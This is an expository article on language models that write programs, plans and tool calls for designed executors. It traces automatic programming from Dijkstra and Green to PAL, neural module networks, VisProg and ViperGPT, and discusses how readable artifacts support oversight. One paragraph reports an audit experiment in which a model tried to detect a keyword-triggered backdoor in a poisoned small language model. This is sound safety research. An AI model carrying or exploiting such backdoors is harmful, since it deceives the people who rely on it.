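# Language models that write code and structured plans for designed systems to execute

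## Designed parts, trained parts and the artifact between them

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. A user supplies a prompt, and the model continues it one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a simple rule picks one to add to the text. These steps repeat until the reply ends.

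A language model can write a computer program, a database query or a list of commands for a robot, and many systems now rely on this. The model writes instructions in a formal notation for conventional software to carry out, rather than delivering the answer itself. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea through calculators, web browsing, code and robots, and gives the practical motive that a model on its own has no access to current information and is poor at exact computation. Another motive is control, which rests on a difference between language models and conventional software.

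### Written rules and learned weights

An ordinary program is a designed component, meaning that its behaviour follows from rules that people wrote down. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a delivery app that has a tipping feature for drivers because a human programmed it. Another programmer can find the lines responsible, change one and see what happens, or test each function on inputs for which she knows the right output. For some programs she can also prove mathematically that the code meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do.

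A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, not from rules that someone wrote. The weights are numbers that the network multiplies with its input and adds up, layer after layer, and the largest language models have many billions of them. Developers choose the network's layout, the data and the training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the weights over many rounds towards values that improve the network's predictions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of these networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Amodei compares the developer to a gardener, who chooses the water, the light and the trellis but has little control over the exact shape of the plant.

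The opacity of trained models matters for controllability, the ability of people to predict, check, correct, limit or stop what a system does. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as often difficult to predict, "even for developers". According to Amodei, firms keep such models out of some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set the limits on their behaviour. The opacity is also a legal obstacle where the law requires an explanation, as it does for mortgage decisions.

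Weights are partly readable. By the time of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features" (patterns of activity that match a recognisable concept) in one mid-sized commercial model, though he thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more. In November 2026, after a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and write weights directly, several groups tried a blunter method. They printed the weights of a small network as text and asked a leading language model to explain them.

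The clearest success came with a network that had never been trained. In a single reply and without tools, Astra wrote the 20,486 weights of a network that plays the computer game Breakout. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate that network into Python without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The network was in effect a program, since only 815 of its weights were nonzero and most of its units worked as on/off switches.

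Astra could tell much less from networks trained in the usual way. Given the weights of a network for Whac-A-Mole, it named the game in all three attempts but wrongly assumed that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, rather than by choosing the "do nothing" action. In a test closer to a safety audit, Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two small language models and told it that one was poisoned. A keyword made the poisoned model produce gibberish. When the poisoning lasted throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all 10 attempts, but it never found the keyword or described the behaviour.

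Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar split when he gave Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Its local arithmetic was sound, but its account of what the weights meant was unreliable. One of the networks sorted satellite photographs by type of land with 99.57% accuracy, and Opus 5.5 took it for a classifier of animal photographs. Both studies were quick (one was a three-day sprint, the other mostly single runs), so the exact rates are not very reliable. Network size also seems to matter. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457, which is still tiny compared with any commercial language model. It is therefore not yet possible to read the weights of the models people actually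 use as one reads a program.

### Request, artifact and result

If people cannot read the model, they can at least make it write something that they can read. The arrangement has three parts:

request *x* → **writing model** → artifact *a* → **executor** → result *y*

The writing model, M, is a trained language model that turns a request *x*, usually in ordinary language, into an artifact *a*. The artifact may be a program, a logical formula, a database query, a tool call (a structured request for other software to do something) or a plan. The executor, E, is a designed component that turns *a* into a result *y* by fixed rules. In symbols, *a* = M(*x*) and *y* = E(*a*).

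The executor depends on the artifact. An interpreter, such as the one that comes with Python, is a program that runs code statement by statement. A solver takes conditions written in a formal notation and searches for values that satisfy them all, or for a proof that no such values exist. Databases answer queries, robot controllers turn commands into movement, and tool runtimes carry out requests such as sending an e-mail.

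*When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) defines a strict form of this arrangement. An unchanging model, called a finite number of times, writes a program. A deterministic executor (one that always gives the same output for the same input) then computes the result from that program, with no access to outside knowledge. The arrangement is attractive because the model can affect the result only through the program, which a person can inspect.

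Working systems often fit this description only loosely. The answer to a database query also depends on the stored records, so *y* = E(*a*, *s*), where *s* is the state of the world outside the artifact. A tool call can change *s*. Many systems also send *y* back to the model, which writes its next artifact in response. A person following the whole process can then read each artifact but can't see how the model processes each result.

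### Olivia's bagels

A very small case shows the division of labour. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL* (the name stands for "program-aided language models"), took up a school problem: Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each; how much money does she have left? The solution takes the form of a Python program, which looks like this except for the names it gives to the quantities:

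```python
dollars_at_start = 23
bagels_bought = 5
price_per_bagel = 3
dollars_spent = bagels_bought * price_per_bagel
dollars_left = dollars_at_start - dollars_spent
print(dollars_left)
```

The researchers wrote the program themselves and put it in the prompt with seven similar examples for the model to imitate. They deliberately left the final answers out of the examples. When a new question follows the examples, the model writes a new program in the same pattern, which the researchers run in Python.

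Suppose the bagel question were the new one. The model would pick out the three quantities, name them, and work out that the cost is a product and the remainder a difference. Python would then multiply 5 by 3, subtract 15 from 23 and print 8, a number that appears nowhere in what the model wrote. The method was meant to leave the calculation to Python, and it also improved accuracy on school mathematics with the models of 2022.

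The usual alternative at the time was a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes in ordinary language before its answer. There the model also does the arithmetic itself, token by token, and its answer need not follow from the earlier lines. When the model writes a program instead, the result comes only from the written steps. The program is therefore a faithful explanation of the result, though it does not explain why the model chose those steps.

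Python would also run a wrong program. If the program had a plus sign in place of the multiplication sign, it would calculate that Olivia spends 8 dollars and keeps 15, and the interpreter would print 15 without reporting an error. A silent error occurs when an artifact runs normally but gives a wrong result. Such an artifact lacks translation fidelity, the preservation of the request's meaning in the artifact. Gao and colleagues promise an accurate answer only if the program is correct, and writing a correct program is most of the difficulty.

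An executable text also doesn't have to be readable. Gao and colleagues rewrote the bagel program with single-letter variable names, so that the fourth line became `d = b * c`, and Python still prints 8. Descriptive names help a person compare the code with the question. They also help the model, which solved fewer problems when the examples in its prompt lacked them.

### Powers over an artifact

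The bagel program gives a person several kinds of hold over the system that the weights of the writing model do not.

- She can read it before it runs. Six lines take a few seconds, and she needs no access to the model that wrote them. Whether people do read such code is a separate matter.

- She can edit it. If bagels go up to 4 dollars, she changes one digit, and the lines that use the price show what the change will do. Gao and colleagues used this to build a harder test set: they put larger numbers into the questions, made the same change in programs that had given correct answers, and ran them again to get the new answers. Their description of the procedure contains an accidental warning. Olivia gets 15687 dollars in the question and 15678 in the program, a slip that would leave her 9 dollars short with no error message. People can edit weights too, in a sense, or have a model do it.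 *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) recounts how Astra repaired the network that steered a simulated car by changing 3.5% of its 171,664 weights, after which the car succeeded in all 1,024 trials. But that is about 6,000 altered numbers, and the trials are the only evidence of what they do.

- She can refuse it. Until the executor starts, nothing has happened outside the model, and a person or an automatic rule can stop the process there, whether the artifact is a sum about bagels or an order to delete a folder. There is no corresponding place among the weights where one proposed action lies ready for inspection.

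- She can limit what it can touch. An operator can run a program with no network connection, with a few files it may read and none it may change, and with a time limit. These limits hold whatever the program contains, provided that the people who built them did so competently. A restriction in a prompt is weaker. In the Breakout experiment, Goworek and colleagues told the two models not to run the network or look for help elsewhere, and they list among their limitations that these were instructions and not enforced limits. They had to have another model check afterwards that nobody had broken them.

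- She can run it again with the same result. The program prints 8 however often she starts it, so a second person can confirm the first one's finding. The writing model may well produce a different program for the same question, because the rule that picks each token usually involves chance; Gao and colleagues made use of this by drawing 40 programs per question and taking the most common answer. Repeatability lapses if a program consults a clock or a database that has changed in the meantime.

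All five powers are clearly real for Olivia's bagels, because the program is short, it changes nothing outside itself, and each line has one meaning. It is much less clear that they hold when the artifact runs to thousands of lines or when a robot has to act on it within a second. Each kind of artifact therefore has to be tested to find out which of these powers are real in practice and which decisions remain inside the writing model.

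Researchers can measure much of this by counting how many forbidden actions a tool runtime blocks, how many database queries run without error but return the wrong records, and how many planted faults a human reviewer catches in the time reviewers actually have. A check that exists in the design but fails at the speed or scale at which the system operates should count for little.

Some decisions stay with the model because they have to be made before the first line of the artifact. Another example from Gao and colleagues asks how many vegetables a person has if they own a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges. The program lists five kinds of vegetable with their quantities, and Python only adds 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2 to get 7. No rule in Python supplies or checks the judgement that a potato counts as a vegetable and a fridge does not.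 When a model writes the program, the model makes that judgement, and a reader can see the resulting list but not how the model arrived at it.

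## Automatic programming from the 1960s to the 1980s and its ideal of correctness by construction

Researchers were trying to make machines write programs about fifty years before language models could do it. In the 1940s, "automatic programming" meant automating the punching of paper tape, and in the 1950s it meant a compiler, which translates a language such as Fortran into processor instructions. By the late 1960s, some artificial intelligence researchers wanted a person to state only what a program must do and have a machine work out how to do it.

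Automatic programming researchers designed their program writers to work by rules of logic, so each program could come with a proof that it met its specification, which the bagel program did not have.

### Deriving a program by hand

Proofs about programs already existed, but people usually wrote the program first and tried to prove it correct afterwards. In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1968) instead starts from the specification and derives a correct program from it. This ideal is now called correctness by construction. Each step from specification to program preserves correctness, so the finished program needs no later proof.

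Dijkstra's example is a buffer that two processes share. A producer adds portions of data to it and a consumer removes them, but the consumer must never try to remove a portion from an empty buffer. He introduces a variable *n* for the number of portions, which turns the requirement into the inequality *n* ≥ 0, and then checks each action against it. Adding a portion raises *n*, so it cannot break the inequality. Removing one breaks it only if *n* is 0, so the program must make the consumer wait in that case only. Dijkstra admits that this is obvious in such a small example, but he expected the same method to find all the dangerous points in systems where they are not obvious. He had already used it to build a whole multiprogramming system, one that runs several programs at once.

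Dijkstra did not think a machine could do this work. "Derive" was not meant to suggest "any form of automatism", he wrote, because all non-trivial programming involves mathematical invention. Some readers of his draft complained that the last step of the buffer derivation still came out of a magician's box, and he conceded in the paper that he had not been able to fix this. According to the retrospective *Correct by construction* (2018), he nevertheless became convinced that only formal verification could avert a looming "software crisis", although programmers found the one method then available for structured programs hard to use.

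### Extracting a program from a proof

Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute, automated the derivation. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) used QA3, a theorem prover, which is a program that searches for a proof of a statement starting from axioms, or statements it takes as given. Green phrased each problem as a claim that something exists, and had QA3 record what it found while proving the claim.

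His simplest case is a plan for a robot. One axiom puts an object at point *b* in the starting state. Two more state that pushing it from *b* to *c* puts it at *c*, and that pushing it from *c* to *d* puts it at *d*. QA3 is asked whether there is a state in which the object is at *d*. It assumes that there is none and attaches a note to this assumption, with a blank for the state. It then works backwards. A push from *c* would put the object at *d*, so QA3 fills in that push as the last action. A push from *b* would put it at *c*, so QA3 fills in that push as the action before. The object starts at *b*, so the assumption contradicts the axioms, and the note now holds the plan to push the object from *b* to *c* and then from *c* to *d*.

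Logic can also prove that something exists without identifying it. Suppose that action *i* takes a machine from *a* to either *b* or *c*, and that the goal can be reached from *b* by action *j* and from *c* by action *k*. QA3 could prove that the goal was reachable, but its answer was "*i* then *j*, or *i* then *k*", which a machine cannot execute. To get a usable answer, Green had to add axioms for a test and a conditional. The answer then became "do *i*; if at *b*, do *j*; otherwise do *k*". Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger, who developed the approach over the next two decades, turned this into a general requirement. In their tutorial *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis* (1992), the proof must be constructive enough to indicate a method for computing the output, and that method becomes the program.

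Waldinger had begun with his own system, PROW. Waldinger and Lee (1969) promised that its programs "are free from logical errors and do not have to be debugged". Green explains that PROW's axioms described only the subject of the problem, not the programming language. A separate part of the system then translated the finished proof into code.

### The maximum of two numbers

The standard small example is a program that returns the larger of two numbers *x* and *y*. The specification asks for a number *m* such that

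*m* ≥ *x* and *m* ≥ *y* and (*m* = *x* or *m* = *y*).

It does not include a method for finding *m*. The theorem to prove is that such an *m* exists for every *x* and *y*, and the proof is as follows.

1. The condition in brackets leaves two candidates, *x* and *y*.
2. Try *m* = *x*. The specification becomes *x* ≥ *x* and *x* ≥ *y* and (*x* = *x* or *x* = *y*). The first and last parts are always true, so only *x* ≥ *y* remains. Hence *x* is a right answer whenever *x* ≥ *y*.
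3. Try *m* = *y*. By the same reasoning, *y* is a right answer whenever *y* ≥ *x*.
4. For any two numbers, *x* ≥ *y* or *y* ≥ *x*. One of the two cases therefore always applies, and the theorem holds.

The program follows directly:

```
if x >= y then x else y
```

The case split in the proof has become the conditional. The two candidates are the branches, the condition left over in step 2 is the test, and step 4 shows that the branches cover every input.

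Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, derives the same program by calculation. For each candidate statement, he works out the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees the right result. For "set *m* to *x*", this is *x* ≥ *y*. He puts that condition before the statement as a guard, so the statement can run only when the condition is true. A program with only this branch never gives a wrong answer, but it aborts when *x* is smaller than *y*. Adding the branch for *y* removes the abort. If the numbers are equal, both guards are true and either branch may run.

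The guarantee depends on step 4, an axiom about numbers that floating-point arithmetic does not satisfy. That arithmetic includes a special value, "not a number", for which every comparison of the kind in step 4 is false. If *x* has that value, the one-line program returns *y* without reporting an error, while Dijkstra's version aborts because neither guard is true.

The specification can also be wrong. If its author forgets the part in brackets, a program that adds the absolute values of *x* and *y* satisfies the rest, and a prover could certify it as correct. Given 3 and 7, it returns 10. The error is silent, like the wrong sign in the bagel program, but here the mistake is in the specification and the program comes with a valid proof.

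### Induction, recursion and loops

A conditional deals with a fixed number of cases, but a list can have any length, so a program that sorts lists has to repeat itself. In *Toward automatic program synthesis* (1971), Manna and Waldinger stress that a program with loops or recursion requires a proof by mathematical induction. Recursion means that a program calls itself on a smaller input. Green's sorting program, rewritten in plainer notation, shows how the two fit together:

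```
sort(list) = if list is empty then the empty list
             else merge(first(list), sort(rest(list)))
```

Here `merge` puts one number into its proper place in a list that is already in order. The proof is by induction. The empty list needs no sorting, and if the program sorts the rest of a list correctly, merging in the first number sorts the whole list. The assumption that the program sorts the rest correctly is the induction hypothesis, and it becomes the call `sort(rest(list))` in the program. To sort 3, 1, 2, the program sorts 1, 2 and then merges in the 3. Each call gets a shorter list, so the process ends.

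Green gave QA3 a great deal of help with this problem. He defined a sorted list, specified and supplied the merging function, chose the new function's name and number of arguments, and wrote the induction hypothesis into the question. QA3 still could not produce the program in a reasonable time, although Green found a proof by hand using only the steps available to it. It succeeded after he rewrote the axioms. It had solved a much easier problem, putting two different numbers in order, with six axioms.

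Dijkstra found in a 1975 paper that loops were the hard part of deriving a program by hand. His example computes the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers, the largest number that divides both. He first chooses an invariant, a relation that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that the current pair has the same greatest common divisor as the original pair. He also needs a quantity that shrinks on each pass but cannot shrink forever, and he uses the sum of the pair. Subtracting the smaller number from the larger preserves the invariant and reduces the sum. The loop stops when the two numbers are equal, and either one is the answer. For example, 12 and 18 become 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. Once the invariant is chosen, the rest is close to routine. Dijkstra concluded that conditionals were now "reasonably straightforward", but that a loop still required "the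 invention" of an invariant and a shrinking quantity.

### Adding knowledge

Another line of work started from programs that were already correct but slow. In 1977 Rod Burstall and John Darlington published a system that rewrites such a program in steps that preserve its meaning. One of their examples is the Fibonacci sequence, where *f*(*n*+2) = *f*(*n*+1) + *f*(*n*). Run as written, this definition recomputes the same values, and the work grows exponentially. Defining a new function *g*(*n*) as the pair *f*(*n*+1), *f*(*n*) avoids this. Substituting the definition of *f* shows that *g*(*n*+1) consists of the sum of the two numbers in *g*(*n*), followed by the first of them, so each new pair takes a single addition. The rewriting steps are mechanical, but the user had to supply the definition of *g*, which Burstall and Darlington called a "eureka".

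Researchers tried to supply more of this insight as rules. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) describes DEDALUS, a system with more than a hundred rules, many of them about numbers, lists and sets, that repeatedly transforms a specification until it becomes a program. In *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1978; journal version 1980), they combined transformation rules with induction in a single proof method. A person using this method chose which rule to apply next.

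Green's next project, PSI, accepted descriptions of programs through English dialogue and examples. Its coding component held some 400 rules of programming knowledge and could produce short programs for tasks such as sorting lists or finding prime numbers. Robert Balzer, at the University of Southern California, worked on the earlier stage of interpreting specifications. In *Imprecise Program Specification*, Balzer (1975) asks how a machine could understand a loosely worded specification, and his group later built a prototype that turned a few informal specifications into formal ones. By 1990 Douglas Smith's KIDS, developed at the research institute Green had founded, had helped users derive dozens of programs. The user formally described the subject and chose the algorithm's overall strategy. KIDS then worked out most of the detail and made the program faster.

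### Why progress stalled

A correct proof is hard to find, though easy to check, because a prover can apply many axioms to many statements at each step, and most combinations do not lead to a proof. QA3 made this worse because it did not separate facts about the problem from facts about the programming language, so it kept trying axioms where they were of no use. Users could change its search strategy, which took Green and his colleagues anything from a few minutes to several days. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, a report from the same institute, calls the early systems "unimpressive" compared with a human programmer. It attributes this partly to weak theorem proving and partly to the unnatural language in which people had to state their problems.

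The provers also lacked a programmer's knowledge of the subject. Deriving a program for the greatest common divisor depends on the fact that subtracting one number from the other leaves the divisor unchanged, which no rule of logic supplies. For a sorting program, somebody had to think of merging. Each new subject needed new axioms or rules, and the people who wrote them had to understand both the subject and the prover.

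Writing the specification could be harder than writing the program. Green's sorting program fits on one line, but he needed several axioms to define sorting. Specifications are also easy to get wrong. Green's definition requires the output to be in strictly increasing order and to have the same members as the input, so 1, 2 counts as a sorted version of 2, 1, 2, even though one of the 2s is missing. Green avoided the problem by limiting the task to lists without repeated numbers, but a user who overlooked that limit would get a proof that the program met a definition they did not intend.

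### The critics and the replies

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas, who had just resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for missile defence, wrote that automatic programming had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. On this view, a formal specification is a program in a new language, and researchers in the field were building compilers. Parnas added that automatic programming could not help with missile defence, because nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a trustworthy specification.

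The historical part of Parnas's argument is fair, since people did use "automatic programming" to describe Fortran compilers. But a Fortran program describes a method, whereas the specifications that Manna and Waldinger gave to DEDALUS describe a purpose without giving the algorithm. The specification of the maximum, for example, does not contain the case split, so synthesis had to supply it. Parnas's point about missile defence is much harder to answer, because no proof can make up for not knowing what the program should do.

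In 1988 Charles Rich and Richard Waters of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who were building a programming assistant, criticised the popular image of automatic programming. They called it a myth that an ordinary user could briefly state a request on any subject and receive a finished program. They argued that no system in the near future could be fully automatic, cover all subjects and serve people who do not program at the same time, so builders would have to give up one of these aims. They also denied that requirements could ever be complete, because a short request leaves most decisions open and users often discover what they want only when they see a result. They therefore favoured an assistant that works with a programmer.

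In EWD667, a note from the late 1970s, Dijkstra attacked the "foolishness" of programming in natural language. He regarded formal notation as a privilege, though many people saw it as a burden that machines should lift from them. A formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, and these exclude much nonsense that is hard to avoid, or even notice, in ordinary language. Balzer's work amounts to a reply. He argued that people leave things out of a description because the listener can fill them in from context, and that a machine could do the same and return a formal specification for them to check. This answers Dijkstra only if people do check the specification, and Balzer's prototype was too small to show whether they would.

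The old systems guaranteed that a program matched its specification, but people had to turn what they wanted into that specification. A language model accepts requests in ordinary words on almost any subject, which Rich and Waters thought was out of reach. But its program may not do what the user meant, and it comes with no proof of correctness unless someone also states a specification and has the model write a proof that a machine can check, as some recent systems do.

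## Programs that assemble vision modules, from neural module networks to ViperGPT

A program that answers questions about pictures has to call trained networks to interpret them, because nobody has written axioms for what a dog looks like in a photograph. Cordell Green could write axioms for sorting because a sorted list has an exact definition. Since the program relies on trained networks, its executor is only partly a designed component, and a person can read the whole program and still not know what its steps do.

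### One network per question

In visual question answering, a system answers a question about an image. Most systems in 2015 passed every question through the same neural network. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) built a different network for each question from small reusable networks they called modules.

A standard grammatical parser first analyses the question, and hand-written rules shorten it, so that "what color is the truck" becomes `color(truck)`. More rules turn this expression into a layout, a plan of which modules to use and how to connect them. The system connects the modules and runs the network on the image. The modules mostly exchange heat maps, grids of numbers that are high where the image contains something relevant. One kind of module makes a heat map for a word such as "red", another shifts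 a map (upwards, for "above"), and others merge two maps or turn a map into an answer.

A later study, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, has a good example. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

Suppose the image shows a black dog and a brown one. `find[dogs]` should mark both, and `count` turns the marks into 2. For the other side of the comparison, `filter[black]` should keep only the black dog from the same two marks, which gives a count of 1. The counts differ, so `equal` returns false for the sentence.

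Andreas and colleagues trained all their modules together, using only images, questions and answers. The dog module, for example, got no images with the dogs outlined. When an answer was wrong, training adjusted the weights of every module that had contributed to it. The dog module is used for both "where is the dog?" and "what color is the dog?", and detecting dogs helps answer both, so training tends to turn it into a dog detector, though this isn't guaranteed. The researchers called the labels "a notational convenience" because they had not designed the module labelled "cat" to recognise cats, or initialised it to do so.

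On SHAPES, a purpose-built set of yes/no questions about coloured shapes, the module networks got 90.6% right. A conventional network got 65.3%, and always giving the more common answer would have got 63.0%. On real photographs, the lead was only about one point (55.1% against 54.1%). There, the system combined the modules' output with that of a second network, which read only the question and could guess that a bear is brown, so the module layout did not show everything that produced the answer. Without this second network, the modules scored 42.7% on a development test, below the 48.8% of a network that never saw the image.

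### Learning to write the layout

The parser was a weak point. It turned "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into `be(people, likely)`, which leaves out the work day. In 2017, two groups each replaced the parser with a trained network that wrote the layout. These networks were early, much smaller relatives of today's language models. Both groups tested their systems on CLEVR, which pairs computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with long, intricate questions. Software generates each question from a program, so the correct program is always known.

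In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) explain that a program generator and its modules are hard to train from answers alone, because the generator has to choose functions before it has any information about what they do, while the modules have to learn what to do from programs that may be wrong. They therefore first trained the generator on a small number of correct programs, then froze it and trained the modules on the programs it produced. Finally, they tuned both together by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out programs and gets a reward when the answer is right.

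In *Learning to Reason* (2017), Hu, Andreas and colleagues wrote rules that convert CLEVR's programs into module layouts. Their network first learned to imitate these layouts, then searched for better ones by reinforcement learning.

| System | Help with layouts during training | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 700,000 correct programs | 96.9% |
| | 18,000 correct programs | 95.4% |
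| | 9,000 correct programs | 88.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | rule-made layouts, then reinforcement learning | 83.7% |
| | rule-made layouts only | 78.9% |
| | none | 69.0% |

People scored 92.6% on a sample of the questions. The two systems processed the images with different networks, so they can only be compared loosely, but within each system, training on example programs clearly helped. Without those examples, the modular system of Hu and colleagues was barely better than a network without modules, which scored 68.5%. Relatively few examples were enough, though. CLEVR contains about 450,000 different programs, so a generator that had seen 18,000 could not simply have memorised them.

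A readable program did make some mistakes easy to find. When Johnson and colleagues trained their system only on questions with short programs, it answered 95.9% of short-program questions correctly but only 55.3% of long-program questions, worse than a network without modules (64.3%). The generator was writing programs that were too short. One question was about the number of big rubber objects in front of a grey thing or in front of a large rubber sphere. The program counted the spheres themselves and returned 2 instead of 1. It ran without reporting an error, but anyone who compares it with the question can see the mistake.

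Mistakes inside the modules are harder to see, because a program has the same step labelled "red" whether that step detects a colour or a shape. In another test, every cube in the training images was grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. When the two shapes swapped colours, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 73.7%. Johnson and colleagues point out that if a system never sees a red cube, nothing in its training pushes it to learn that "red" is a colour and not a shape.

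Hu and colleagues observed a `find` module that responded to the word "right" as well as to "metallic red thing". They suggest that it searched mainly the left half of the image because the next step would look to the right of whatever it found. This shortcut is sensible, but the layout doesn't show it. Both groups judged their modules mainly by inspecting images of the network's attention, and Johnson and colleagues concluded from theirs that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions".

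### Whether a module matches its name

Subramanian and colleagues measured the modules' outputs instead of relying on pictures. They used NLVR2, a dataset in which a system judges whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true. They gave the networks correct programs so that a bad layout could not cause a failure. An object detector proposed 36 boxes per image, and each module assigned every box a probability of belonging to its output.

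For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should return. A module's box counted as correct if the module gave it a probability above 0.5 and it overlapped enough with a hand-drawn box. The faithfulness score (F1) combines the proportion of the module's boxes that were correct with the proportion of hand-drawn boxes that the module found. The score runs from 0 to 1, but the best attainable average was 0.89 because the detector's boxes did not always fit the objects.

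The first network, trained only on answers, classified 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a network without modules (71.7%). Its faithfulness score was 0.11. In one image, it counted three objects correctly although `find` had assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes.

The black-dogs program went wrong in a similar way. The network correctly answered "false", but `find[dogs]` missed one of the two dogs because it was already selecting only black dogs, which `filter[black]` was supposed to do. If the network had followed the written steps from there, both counts would presumably have been 1 and it would have answered "true".

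The main suspect was `count`. In this version it had access to the visual features of the image and enough weights of its own to do the finding itself, so training put little pressure on `find` to do its job. Subramanian and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Version of the network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| `count` can use the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` only adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
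| `count` also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| the same, with unrelated words hidden from each module | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| the same, with `find` and `filter` pretrained instead | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| both of these | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Hiding words helps because a language network's representation of one word also contains information about the words around it. In a sentence about llamas eating, `find[llamas]` found no llamas, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. The pretraining used questions from another dataset, for which the researchers could work out the correct boxes.

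The best version lost 2.5 points of accuracy, which Subramanian and colleagues reasonably describe as minimal. But it reached only about half of the attainable faithfulness, and its scores varied widely between objects. `find[dogs]` scored 0.71, while a search for safety pins scored 0.05. Dogs are common in NLVR2, so someone who tested the module on a few dogs would greatly overestimate how well it works. The scores also depend on the calculation method (the best version got between 0.38 and 0.62 under three alternatives), although the best and worst versions stayed the same.

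The researchers found the same problem in module networks that answer questions about paragraphs of text. One had a module called `extract-answer`, which could skip all the other steps and pick out an answer directly. Removing it made the remaining modules more faithful but lowered the score from 63.5 to 60.8. Training some modules on their own outputs improved faithfulness and left the score slightly higher (65.7 against 65.3).

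Faithful modules, meaning those that do what their names describe, handled unfamiliar questions better on text but not on images. In a text test with new types of comparison, the extra supervision raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. On images, the least faithful network tended to generalise best, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether modules are faithful.

### Ready-made modules

Large language models removed the need to train a program generator. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presented VisProg, in which OpenAI's GPT-3 writes the program after being shown a few examples of instructions with matching programs. GPT-3 does not receive the image. The program can call any of 20 modules, some of them existing vision models and others ordinary code for cropping, counting or arithmetic. For example, to determine whether a small truck is to the left or right of people wearing helmets,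 the program locates the people, crops the area to their left and checks it for a small truck. It answers "left" if it finds one and "right" otherwise, so if the vision model fails to detect the truck, the program answers "right" wherever the truck is.

On GQA, a benchmark of questions with several parts, VisProg got 50.5% right, compared with 47.8% for the question-answering model it used as a module. On NLVR2 it got 62.4%, well below the 76.3% of a network trained for that task.

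ViperGPT went further. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, gave Codex, a language model for writing code, a description of the available functions and had it write ordinary Python. Asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, Codex wrote a program that amounts to this:

```python
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids = image.find("kid")
answer = len(muffins) // len(kids)
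```

The vision model found eight muffins and two children, and Python divided 8 by 2. If the model had missed a child, the program would have returned eight muffins per child without raising an error.

ViperGPT beat other systems that had no training for the task. On RefCOCO, a benchmark for finding the object that a phrase describes, it was correct in 72.0% of cases, against 58.6% for the best of those systems and 94.0% for a model trained for the task. On GQA it scored 48.1%, against 44.7% for BLIP-2, which it uses as its question-answering module, and 72.1% for the best trained system.

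Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true of the order of the steps, since Python executes the program as written. Using separately trained models also avoids one cause of the trouble in module networks, because the models cannot take over one another's work. But the guarantee does not cover whether `find("kid")` finds the children. Surís and colleagues had no labelled data to check the modules' outputs against, so they replaced one module at a time with an uninformative default and measured how much the results deteriorated. This tests whether a module is useful but not whether it does the job it is named for, since the `count` module that did the finding was useful too.

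A readable program built from opaque modules is informative only to the extent that each module does what its name describes. Some names are also very general. ViperGPT's `simple_query` function, for example, puts any question about an image to BLIP-2. A program that passed the user's whole question to this function would be easy to read but would not explain how the answer was reached.

VisProg shows its user the result of every step, and people can check some of these results against the photograph. When Gupta and Kembhavi used these displays to reword instructions that had failed (asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item", for example), the score for naming people and objects in pictures rose from 63.7 to 75.7. The displays also showed that wrong programs were the largest source of errors on GQA, affecting 16% of the samples. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning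 via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) repeated this error analysis with 300 examples from three datasets and found very few wrong programs, with most of the errors coming from the vision models.

### Models that see and write

By 2025, researchers were using VisProg and ViperGPT as baselines for newer systems. In *No Labels, No Problem* (2025), VisProg scored 46.9% and ViperGPT 42.0% on a subset of GQA, against 63.0% for a system built on a small language model trained to reason about images and locate objects. ViperGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5, and the comparison did not include a multimodal model (one that takes in images as well as text) answering the questions directly, so it does not settle whether programs still help.

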